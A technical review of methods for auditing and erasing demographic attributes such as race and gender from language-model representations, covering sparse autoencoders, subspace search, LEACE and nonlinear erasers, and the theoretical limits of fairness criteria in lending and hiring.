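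A dictionary also depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the older GPT-2 and found that, on average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The entries that almost never reappeared were active less often, responded mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments, and had little effect on the model's predictions. Together, these entries spanned much the same subspace in each run, so the SAEs seem to have divided that subspace differently each time.

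This suggests that an auditor should work with subspaces instead of single entries. The unstable entries are still not safe to ignore, because although their effect was small on average over ordinary text, a rare entry could matter to the few applicants whose résumés activate it.

More training data makes SAE features more reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads). In one set-up, the share of features that closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. As the samples grew, the SAEs trained on them rebuilt the model's representations almost as well as the 500-million-token SAE long before they learned the same features. More data did not consistently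 reduce absorption.

Accurately reconstructing a representation is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. In their more realistic setting, four types of SAE captured about 71% of the variation, but three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features, which is a problem for an auditor looking for cues to a small minority.

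On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at or near random values. These partly frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no SAE type that performed perfectly on their artificial data, which they built so that every feature is a direction.

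One standard benchmark closely resembles an auditor's task. Researchers train a classifier on deliberately biased examples, such as ones in which every doctor is male, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they zero the SAE entries tied to gender. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores could fall as an SAE received more training. With 500 entries zeroed, an untrained SAE scored better than a trained one, so a high score on this benchmark is no basis for certifying non-discrimination.

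Direct attempts at debiasing have also had trouble. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, searched photographs of celebrities and measured how much the gender mix of the results differed from that of the whole collection. The gap was 0.114 without edits. Zeroing the SAE's gender entries, the usual method, raised it to 0.260, though with wide variation. Projecting out a single axis built from the SAE's encoder weights lowered it to 0.079. In a mortgage experiment covered later, SAE features did not isolate race at all.

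### Searching for a race subspace by its effect

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) looked for the part of the representation that made decisions change when an applicant's name changed. They did this without dictionaries and allowed the part to have hundreds of dimensions.

Two small models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, gave yes-or-no decisions on invented profiles for university admissions and hiring. Each profile contained a few qualifications and a first name associated with Asian, Black, Latino or White people. In one admissions test, Gemma accepted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. LLaMA hired 83% of Asian applicants and 50% of White applicants.

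Written instructions did not fix the models' biased admissions decisions. Telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion made its decisions more biased and cut its acceptance rate by 25 percentage points. Several other instructions made Gemma reject everyone, while LLaMA often accepted nearly everyone.

The researchers then turned to distributed alignment search, which works as follows.

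1. Take two applicants, a target and a source. In one of their examples the target is Scott, with a grade average of 3.46, and the source is Deandre, with 1.61.
2. Put the source's name on the target's profile and record the model's answer. Gemma accepted the profile under Scott's name and rejected it under Deandre's. This answer is the goal for the next steps.
3. Run the model on both original profiles and stop at a chosen layer and position. Replace one part of the target's representation with the same part of the source's, then let the model finish. This swap is an interchange intervention.
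4. Adjust which part to swap until the answers match those from step 2 as often as possible.

If P projects a representation onto the candidate subspace, the swap is

h′ = h_target − P h_target + P h_source.

Everything outside the subspace, ideally including the grades, still comes from the target. The score is the share of new pairs for which the swap gives the same answer as changing the name. Guessing would be right about half the time.

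Gemma's score reached 66% at the last token of the applicant's name. At the end of the prompt, it reached 85% for admissions (layer 10) and 84% for hiring (layer 12). Nguyen and Tan think the score may be lower at the name because names differ in length, so their matching tokens don't line up. LLaMA's score never exceeded 74%.

The subspaces took up 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072. These sizes don't measure how many directions race occupies, because Nguyen and Tan chose the sizes that reduced bias most, and smaller subspaces needed more training examples. The search also favored any subspace that reproduced the effect of changing the name. Since the names differed in gender as well as race, the subspaces may encode more than race.

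They then tried replacing each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over all races and, separately, deleting the subspace. Their bias score measures how much the decision varies across the four racial groups when qualifications are held fixed, averaged over many sets of qualifications. It runs from 0, when race never matters, to 50.

| Model and task | Original bias | After averaging | Change in acceptance (points) | After deletion | Change in acceptance (points) |
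|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 | 2.6 | +7.6 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2.3 | 0 | −64.4 |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 | +1.1 | 9.5 | −12.7 |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 | −12.5 | 0 | −69.4 |

Averaging cut Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Deletion cut bias more in admissions, but the two bias scores of zero in the table are failures because the models rejected every applicant, so bias scores need to appear alongside acceptance rates.

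Deleting 500 random dimensions also made Gemma reject everyone in both tasks. The deletion damages unrelated features, as in the three-dimensional example but on a larger scale. A random subspace of that size contains about a quarter of the squared length of a typical direction, so almost every feature is partly erased.

Averaging reversed the bias in LLaMA's hiring decisions and made it larger. The share of Asian applicants hired fell from 83% to 20%, and the share of White applicants hired rose from 50% to 85%.

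Nguyen and Tan also applied the subspace they had found for Gemma's admissions decisions to hiring decisions. Averaging within it cut the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7 and barely changed the acceptance rate. But deleting a random subspace in the same test cut the score to 4.0, so only part of the improvement is specific to race.

Changing the prompt from prose to a bulleted list broke the method. Averaging lowered the bias score from 9.5 to 3.1, but by pushing acceptance below 6% for every group. When the profile explicitly stated the applicant's race, averaging in the subspace did little better than averaging the entire representation. With LLaMA, no subspace transferred usefully to another setting.

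Transfer between formats worked in one direction only. A subspace learned from bulleted lists reduced bias in prose prompts from 10.9 to 6.4 and raised acceptance by two points, a difference that Nguyen and Tan describe as puzzling. One possible reason is that the published prompts differ in their instructions as well as their layout. The prose version describes a university that accepts 1% of applicants and asks the model to be very selective, while the list version gives a rate of 20% and asks it to consider carefully. Either difference could have altered how Gemma represents race.

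## What removing a direction guarantees mathematically

How much protection a deletion gives depends on which direction researchers delete. A layer with only two units is enough to show why. Let the protected attribute A be +1 for one group and −1 for the other, with groups of equal size, and let each unit carry A plus some random noise:

x₁ = A + e₁ and x₂ = A + e₂.

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 in the first unit and 4 in the second. The layer therefore holds two copies of the attribute, the second noisier than the first.

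A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the units and predicts the group from its sign. The best probe weights each unit in proportion to one over its noise variance, so its weights are (4, 1) and it relies more on the clean unit. The sum 4x₁ + x₂ averages 5 in one group and −5 in the other, with a variance of 20 in each group, so the probe is right with probability Φ(5/√20) = 86.8%.

Deleting the direction that the probe found, (4, 1), leaves the part of the data at right angles to it, x₁ − 4x₂, which still averages −3 in one group and 3 in the other. A new probe trained on x₁ − 4x₂ is right 64.5% of the time. Deleting (1, 1), the direction from one group's average to the other's, works much better because it leaves x₁ − x₂, in which A cancels out and only noise remains.

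| Direction deleted | What survives | Accuracy of the best new probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ and x₂ | 86.8% |
| The probe's weights, (4, 1) | x₁ − 4x₂ | 64.5% |
| The difference of group means, (1, 1) | x₁ − x₂ | 50% |

The difference of means is the difference between the average representations of the groups defined by the attribute. A probe's weights are chosen to predict the attribute as well as possible, so they rely less on noisy units. The two directions are guaranteed to match only when the noise is equally strong in every direction.

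### From repeated projection to LEACE

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the leftover information with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, deletes its direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe does better than chance. In the two-unit layer, the second round would delete x₁ − 4x₂ and leave nothing. Deleting (1, 1) instead would have kept x₁ − x₂, which in a real network might contain useful information, such as an applicant's experience.

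In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that removing the difference-of-means direction once hid gender in word vectors from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the words' neighbours less. INLP did better on WEAT, a test of biased word associations. But most of its effects appeared after linear probes had failed, so the researchers doubt that INLP removes subtler forms of bias.

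Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly when linear probes fail. A representation X is linearly guarded against an attribute Z if no predictor of the form b + WX has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, a class that includes squared error and the cross-entropy used to train most probes. Their theorem states that X is linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same average representation:

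E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for every group j.

One half of the proof shows that if all groups have the same average representation, no linear predictor does better than a constant guess. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average representation, so its average output is the same for every group. For a convex loss, replacing each group's outputs with their average never increases the loss, so always guessing that shared average does at least as well as the predictor. The other half shows that if the groups' average representations differ, some linear predictor has a lower cross-entropy than any constant.

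Many edits make the averages equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the mean squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here x is a representation and μ is the average over everyone. The whitening matrix W = (Σ_XX^½)⁺ rescales the space so that the units are uncorrelated and vary equally. Σ_XX holds the covariances among the units, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which exists even for matrices with no ordinary inverse. P is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ holds the covariances between the units and the group labels. This span contains the whitened directions that correlate with group membership. W⁺ undoes the whitening.

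For two groups and an invertible Σ_XX, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ δ],

where δ is the difference between the group means. In the two-unit layer this gives

r(x) = x − (1, 1) · (4x₁ + x₂)/5.

LEACE thus uses both directions from the table. It measures the attribute with the probe's weights, (4, 1), and subtracts the result along the difference of means, (1, 1). The mean squared change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for ordinary ablation of (1, 1). What remains is again a multiple of x₁ − x₂.

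A binary attribute needs only one such deletion, however many units carry it. If 500 units each hold a copy, the difference of means is still a single vector, with 500 non-zero entries, and deleting it makes the two groups' averages equal on all 500 units. Linear redundancy at one layer therefore does not by itself defeat erasure. In the previous section's three-dimensional example, the applicant's college still revealed the group because the deleted direction was based on names alone. An attribute with k groups needs at most k − 1 deletions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 grammatical categories from BERT, an older language model from Google, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still predict the category better than always guessing the most common one.

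LEACE was also tested on gender, using Bias in Bios, a set of roughly 400,000 web biographies labelled by gender and by one of 28 occupations. Linear probes could no longer recover gender from BERT's final layer. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men's and women's true-positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. However, refitting the occupation classifier on the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158, while accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Linear probes still could not recover gender from the representations, but the new classifier made more use of whatever differences between men and women remained.

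A different linear eraser would not necessarily prevent this. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proved that erasers which delete the same directions lead to identical predictions after an ordinary linear classifier is refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). LEACE and simple deletion of the difference of means have different effects mainly when the rest of the network stays frozen.

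### What equal averages leave readable

Two groups can have equal averages and still differ. Suppose a representation has two units, and A is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The first unit, x₁, is +1 or −1 with equal probability in both groups, and the second is x₂ = A·x₁, so the units always agree in one group and always disagree in the other. Each unit averages zero in both groups, so the representation is already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves it unchanged, even though the product x₁x₂ equals A for every person.

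A network does not need to multiply to exploit this. The expression

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

equals 2 in one group and 0 in the other, and the standard building blocks of neural networks compute sums of this kind.

Even a linear score followed by a cut-off can separate the groups. Suppose a lender approves everyone for whom x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. The lender then approves half of the group in which the units agree and nobody in the other. Belrose and colleagues list statistical parity of every linear classifier as equivalent to linear guardedness, but their definition of parity covers only the classifier's average score, which is zero in both groups here, and not approvals after a cut-off.

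| How a later step reads the two units | Result when A = +1 | Result when A = −1 | Best guess at A from the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 | no information |
| Approve if x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 50% approved | 0% approved | 75% right |
| Choose among four classes, one per corner | two of the classes | the other two | 100% right |
| Multiply x₁ by x₂ | +1 | −1 | 100% right |

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) analyses the four-class classifier. A multiclass classifier computes one linear score per class and picks the highest. The boundary between any two classes is a straight line, but several boundaries together can mark off a region. With the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the winning class shows which corner a person occupies, and the corner determines A. More generally, the paper proves that if linear boundaries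 divide the space into K regions and everyone within a region belongs to the same group, the predicted labels of some K-class classifier reveal group membership almost completely, even on a linearly guarded representation.

Guarding gives a stronger guarantee for yes-or-no decisions, provided it also holds against readers that use a cut-off. Ravfogel and colleagues show that, for two groups of equal size, if no such reader predicts the group more than ε better than chance, the approval rates differ by at most 2ε. For example, if the best reader is 2 percentage points better than chance, the gap is at most 4 points. In the lending example, the cut-off reader is right 75% of the time, 25 points better than chance, and the gap is 50 points, the most the bound allows.

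They tested this with BERT and the biographies, using RLACE, an earlier linear eraser trained against an adversary. Classifiers that chose between two occupations leaked little about gender. When classifiers were trained specifically to reveal gender through their labels, four to eight labels were enough to recover it perfectly. This is a worst case, since those labels did not stand for occupations. But a language model picks each word from a vocabulary of many thousands, so the guarantee for two-label classifiers does not cover it.

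The same mathematics helps explain the results of Gonen and Goldberg, whose classifier recovered the gender lean of words after researchers had deleted the gender direction. Deleting a direction g of length one changes the squared distance between two words x and y as follows:

‖x′ − y′‖² = ‖x − y‖² − (g · (x − y))².

"Nurse" and "receptionist" leaned towards female to a similar degree, so the subtracted term is close to zero and the words stay about as near to each other as before. The clusters survive because they also depend on all the other dimensions. The deleted direction came from pairs such as "he" and "she", and removing it did not force the averages of the male-leaning and female-leaning words to coincide. Gonen and Goldberg found recoverable gender information after both debiasing methods they examined.

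### When a probe picks up the wrong feature

A deletion can also damage a decision that was fair to begin with. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for a concept such as gender can put weight on features that serve the main task, such as predicting a profession, even when the gender features alone separate the groups perfectly. This happens when the profession features help with the hardest cases, those closest to the boundary between the groups. Using them widens the gap between the groups, which training rewards even if accuracy is already 100%.

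Suppose a representation has two coordinates, p for suitability for a profession and g for gender, and the existing classifier accepts anyone with p above zero. It ignores gender completely. A probe for gender picks up both coordinates and finds the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Deleting that direction changes the suitability coordinate to

p′ = 0.64p − 0.48g.

Two people with p = 0.5 but different genders, g = 1 and g = −1, now have p′ = −0.16 and p′ = 0.80 respectively. The unchanged classifier rejects the first and accepts the second, so an edit meant to remove gender has made the decision depend on it.

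In experiments on synthetic data, sentence comparison and tweets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the task features as the correlation between task and concept grew, until the classifier did no better than chance. When the original classifier did not use the concept, INLP made it either less accurate or dependent on the concept. Another common method trains the classifier jointly with a probe and penalises representations from which the probe can predict the concept. On most datasets, this left about as much of the concept in the representation as ordinary training did. These results also undermine a popular test for whether a model uses a concept, which is to delete the concept and see whether accuracy falls. Accuracy may fall because the deletion damaged task features.

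Replacing the probe with the difference of means avoids one source of error but does not remove the correlation itself. If most nurses in the data are women, the difference between the average woman and the average man includes part of what distinguishes nurses from other people. Holsteg and colleagues designed a linear eraser, SPLICE, for this problem. It makes the group averages equal while keeping each unit's covariance with the task label exactly the same. This is possible only if the task and the attribute do not share a direction. Preserving the task in this way does not determine how the edit affects men and women within one profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes linear guardedness across everyone from conditional leakage, the subject of the next section.

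### From the fitting sample to new people

Researchers have to estimate the group averages from a sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that LEACE's guarantee therefore holds for that sample but not automatically for unseen data. Results on the two can differ enormously when a layer has many units and the sample is small.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 units that vary independently with variance 1 within each group. The true group means are 2 apart, so the best linear probe is right 84% of the time. Someone estimates the direction between the means from a sample of 100 people per group and deletes it. The small estimation errors across all the units add up to a vector about 9 long, compared with 2 for the true difference. The estimated direction is therefore mostly noise, and deleting it barely lowers a probe's accuracy on new people.

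| People per group in the sample | Best probe on the sample's averages after the edit | Best probe on new people after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | no difference to use | 84% |
| 1,000 | no difference to use | 79% |
| 10,000 | no difference to use | 66% |
| 100,000 | no difference to use | 56% |

These figures assume independent units with equal noise. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes estimation easier. But in every row, the eraser would pass an audit that tested only the people whose data was used to fit it.

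Testing on the fitting sample has another problem. Johansson showed, in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024), that projection adds information about the group labels to the data it is meant to remove them from. Once the group averages are equal, each person's representation must be equally similar to both averages, as measured by the dot product. But a person's own group average includes that person, who is perfectly similar to themselves. To balance this, the other members of the group must be, on average, less similar to the person than the members of the opposite group are.

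Johansson exploited this pattern with anti-clustering, which sorts points into groups whose members are as unlike each other as possible. It often reconstructed the original labels perfectly, particularly when dimensions far outnumbered people. This can happen even if the original data were random and unrelated to the labels. An organisation that releases the edited representations of its fitting sample could therefore disclose the attribute it tried to erase. People outside that sample do not face this risk, because their labels are not used to calculate the edit.

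### What later layers can restore

Information that researchers erase at one position can return there in a later layer, because attention heads move information between positions. For example, if researchers perfectly erase gender at the end of the prompt at layer 10, an attention head at layer 14 can copy it back from the applicant's name.

To erase a concept at every layer, researchers must fit the erasers in sequence, because an edit at one layer changes the inputs to every later layer, and the averages measured there on the unedited model no longer apply. Belrose and colleagues do this with concept scrubbing, which works from the first layer to the last. It fits LEACE at one layer, applies it, runs the edited representations through the next layer, and fits again.

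Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing, which linearly erases a concept from every layer's input, on grammatical categories. In LLaMA 7B, it raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69, so the model relied on the grammatical information. Scrubbing with SAL, an earlier linear eraser, raised the error to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a baseline based only on token frequencies. Gender matters less than grammar for predicting most text, so scrubbing it might raise the error less, but Belrose and colleagues leave narrower concepts to future work. Scrubbing also prevents only linear predictors from recovering the concept from a layer's input, and the model's layers are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use it.

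A network can compensate for an ablation even without another copy in the text. Imagine a component that adds to the representation whatever part of A is missing:

added amount = A − (current reading of A).

In the unedited network the reading is already A, so the component adds nothing and looks irrelevant. After the direction is ablated, the reading is zero and the component adds A back in full. To do this, it must get A from another source, such as an earlier position or a nonlinear code like the one in the agreeing and disagreeing units. Ablating components one at a time in the intact network would not reveal its role.

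Normalisation can have a similar but milder effect. Many language models rescale each representation to a standard size before passing it to a layer. If an ablation removes 36% of a representation's squared length, rescaling multiplies everything that remains by 1/√0.64 = 1.25, including any faint copies of the attribute. Belrose and colleagues avoid this by applying their edit after normalisation.

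It is less clear how often real networks compensate for the deletion of a demographic attribute. Hu and colleagues suspected compensation in their experiments on race-related neurons, but the neurons they missed could equally have been already active before the deletion.

### Erasers for nonlinear readers

To block every possible reader, an eraser has to make the whole distribution of representations the same in each group. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, pursue this with LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between groups:

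MMD² = average k within group 1 + average k within group 2 − 2 × average k between the groups.

The function k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) measures how close two people's representations are, and σ sets the scale. If the groups overlap completely, people are as close to members of the other group as to their own, and the MMD is zero. The agreeing and disagreeing units have identical averages, but their MMD² is about 0.75 with σ = 1, so MMD detects a difference that LEACE cannot.

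Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with two earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, on the biographies. Nonlinear probes recovered gender from the original BERT representations 99.4% of the time. In the version shown here, LEOPARD runs after an adapted form of LEACE, and the user chooses how many of BERT's 768 dimensions to keep.

| Representation | Gender recovered | Occupation predicted |
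|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Bringing gender recovery to within a point of guessing lowered accuracy on the task by 26 points, partly because occupation and gender are correlated in these biographies, so erasing gender removes evidence about occupation. Accuracy fell less for tweets, where the attribute was dialect (African American or standard English). Recovery of dialect fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, and accuracy at predicting whether a tweet was happy or sad fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM did better on the tweets, with 53.7% and 73.9%.

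The 54.1% result also shows that predictions can differ considerably by gender even when a probe barely beats the 53.5% scored by always guessing the larger gender. Probe accuracy is therefore a crude measure of disparity here. Saillenfest and Lemberger added up the gaps between men's and women's predicted rates across all 28 occupations. The total was 0.57 for the original representations and still 0.29 with 50 dimensions kept. Equalising the rates in the second case would require changing the predicted occupation of about 14% of one gender.

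Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, erase an attribute from a representation in many small steps. Each round trains a network to reduce HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. The network is also trained to preserve information about the task and the original representation. A second step then rearranges the result so that task information is easier to keep in the next round.

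Obliviator reduced the accuracy of several kinds of nonlinear probe to close to chance. The best earlier methods left them 12 to 14 points above chance on versions of BERT fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above on unmodified BERT. When Obliviator had access to the task labels, it removed dialect from tweets with minimal loss of accuracy in predicting their sentiment. On the biographies, the loss was clear for BERT but mild for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which separates gender from occupation more cleanly.

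Those favourable results depend on representative data. Akbari and colleagues also fitted the eraser to a skewed sample in which 80% of happy tweets, but only 20% of sad ones, were in African American English. The loss in accuracy grew with the skew. An employer whose past records contain few women in senior jobs would have the same problem.

HSIC is also estimated from a finite sample, so a value near zero is evidence of independence, not proof. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* therefore starts from conditions that would yield a guarantee. It seeks an encoding that is independent of the attribute but can still rebuild the original representation when combined with it. Independence would prevent any nonlinear reader from recovering the attribute, and accurate rebuilding would show that little other information was lost. But the guarantee holds only to the extent that training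 achieves independence. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block all nonlinear readers without damaging the representation, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the attribute could be present in encrypted form.

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) offers a narrower guarantee, which covers the group statistics that the user selects. The method turns each representation into a long list of cosines of random weighted sums, so that many nonlinear patterns appear as differences between group averages. It then deletes the directions along which the selected statistics differ between groups. The simplest version compares only averages, and higher-order versions also compare spread and more detailed features of each group's distribution.

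On tweets, comparing only averages left 97.5% of the original HSIC, and the third-order version left 43%. Both results are far from erasure, although the researchers chose their settings for task performance rather than maximum removal. On the biographies, KINDER raised occupation accuracy from 80.1% to 82.1% and cut the typical gap in true-positive rates from 19.6 to 14.3 points, averaged over three runs. LEACE lowered accuracy slightly, to 79.4%, but cut the gap further, to 13.0 points, even though its guarantee covers only linear predictors.

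## Why a decision can be unfair after complete erasure

Even if an eraser works perfectly, so that nobody can tell from the edited representation which group a person belongs to, decisions computed from that representation can still discriminate. The third step of the four-step inference is therefore false, as a small example shows.

Suppose half of the applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the representation of each applicant is a single bit. The bit is 1 for members of group A who would repay and members of group B who would default, and 0 for everyone else. It is 1 for half of each group, so it carries no information about group membership. A lender who approves everyone with a 1 lends only to those who would repay in group A and only to those who would default in group B. Approval rates are equal, as demographic parity requires, but the true-positive and false-positive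 rates each differ by 100 percentage points. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses the same construction to show that a representation can be independent of an attribute even though anyone who also knows the outcome can recover the attribute exactly from it.

A network is unlikely to learn exactly this bit, but milder versions of the problem are unavoidable when one group repays more often than the other.

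### Independence overall and within each outcome

Let H be the representation, with A, Y and Ŷ as before. Overall independence means that H has the same distribution in both groups:

P(H | A = 0) = P(H | A = 1).

Outcome-conditional independence compares only people with the same outcome:

P(H | A = 0, Y = y) = P(H | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen et al., 2026) shows that these conditions guarantee different fairness measures. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose representation falls in a certain region. If H is independent of A overall, the same share of each group falls in that region, so demographic parity holds. If H is independent of A within each outcome, the region contains the same share of each group's repayers and the same share of each group's defaulters, so equalized odds holds.

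Most erasers aim to make representations independent of group overall, or to achieve a linear version of that independence. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) instead trained networks to align the groups' representations within each outcome.

The two conditions conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with Y = 1. Let π₀ and π₁ be the base rates, and suppose equalized odds holds, with true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f in both groups. The approval rate in group a is then

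πₐt + (1 − πₐ)f,

and the approval rates of the two groups differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(t − f).

For example, suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and the lender approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups. It then approves 58% of group A and 34% of group B, a gap of 24 points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate (t = f), which would make its decisions no better than chance at telling them apart. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a graphical method.

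### The price of equal approval rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated how many errors demographic parity forces on a decision-maker. If a lender approves 45% of a group in which 60% would repay, it must wrongly reject at least 15% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its approval rate and its base rate. When both groups have the same approval rate p, their error rates e₀ and e₁ satisfy

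e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p − π₀| + |p − π₁| ≥ |π₁ − π₀|.

The two error rates therefore sum to at least the base-rate gap, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more. Improving the network cannot lower this limit, because the proof assumes nothing about how the network works.

A lender who knew exactly who would repay could reach the limit but not beat it. With base rates of 60% and 30%, it could make the following choices:

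| Approval rate in both groups | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Repayers approved, A | Repayers approved, B | Defaulters approved, A | Defaulters approved, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 75% | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 43% |

The lender can choose which group bears the errors, but the two groups' error rates sum to 30 points in every row. Every row also violates equalized odds, even though the lender has perfect foresight. Zhao and Gordon point out that the bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. If the group that bears all the errors makes up 5% of applicants, its 30% error rate adds only 1.5 points to the lender's overall error, which the lender may not notice.

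Zhao and Gordon also proved that if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar, learning a group-independent representation helps bring the groups' total error rates closer together. But groups with equal total error rates can still have different kinds of errors. In the middle row, all of group A's errors are wrongful rejections and all of group B's are bad loans.

### Seven prediction tasks

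Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of independence on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The task in Adult is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and in the Dutch census data, whether they have a high-level occupation. The other tabular tasks concern local crime rates, credit default and reoffending. The X-ray tasks are to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The groups compared are women and men in Adult, the Dutch census data and both X-ray tasks.

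To widen the base-rate gaps, the researchers removed half the positive examples from the group that had fewer of them. In the Dutch training data, this left 20% of women and 62% of men with high-level occupations. They then used fair normalizing flows, a method that remaps the groups' data so that their distributions match, either overall or within each outcome.

The table gives the equalized-odds gap and the AUROC, a measure of accuracy equal to the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

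| Task | Gap, unedited | Gap, overall alignment | Gap, within outcomes | AUROC, unedited | AUROC, overall alignment | AUROC, within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
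| COMPAS reoffending | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-ray, cardiomegaly | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Overall alignment cut the demographic-parity gap to between 0.01 and 0.05 on every task, as the theory predicts. The drawback was clearest in the Dutch results. The original model treated men and women with the same outcome almost alike, but overall alignment created a large difference between them. On average, the aligned model also overestimated women's chance of a high-level occupation by 22 percentage points and underestimated men's by about the same amount.

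Aligning the groups within each outcome gave the smallest equalized-odds gap on every task except Communities and Crime, which has only 400 test rows.

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The researchers tuned each model's cut-off on validation data. With a standard cut-off of 0.5 instead, overall alignment lowers Adult's gap from 0.39 to 0.06, because the aligned model then predicts high incomes for very few people of either sex. The Dutch gap still rises, from 0.06 to 0.22. The gap of 0.08 on Adult is also doubtful, since the paper's run-by-run results for outcome-conditional alignment show gaps between 0.41 and 0.48. Probes could still recover sex fairly well among people with the same outcome in those runs, so the runs may come from a version with less complete alignment.

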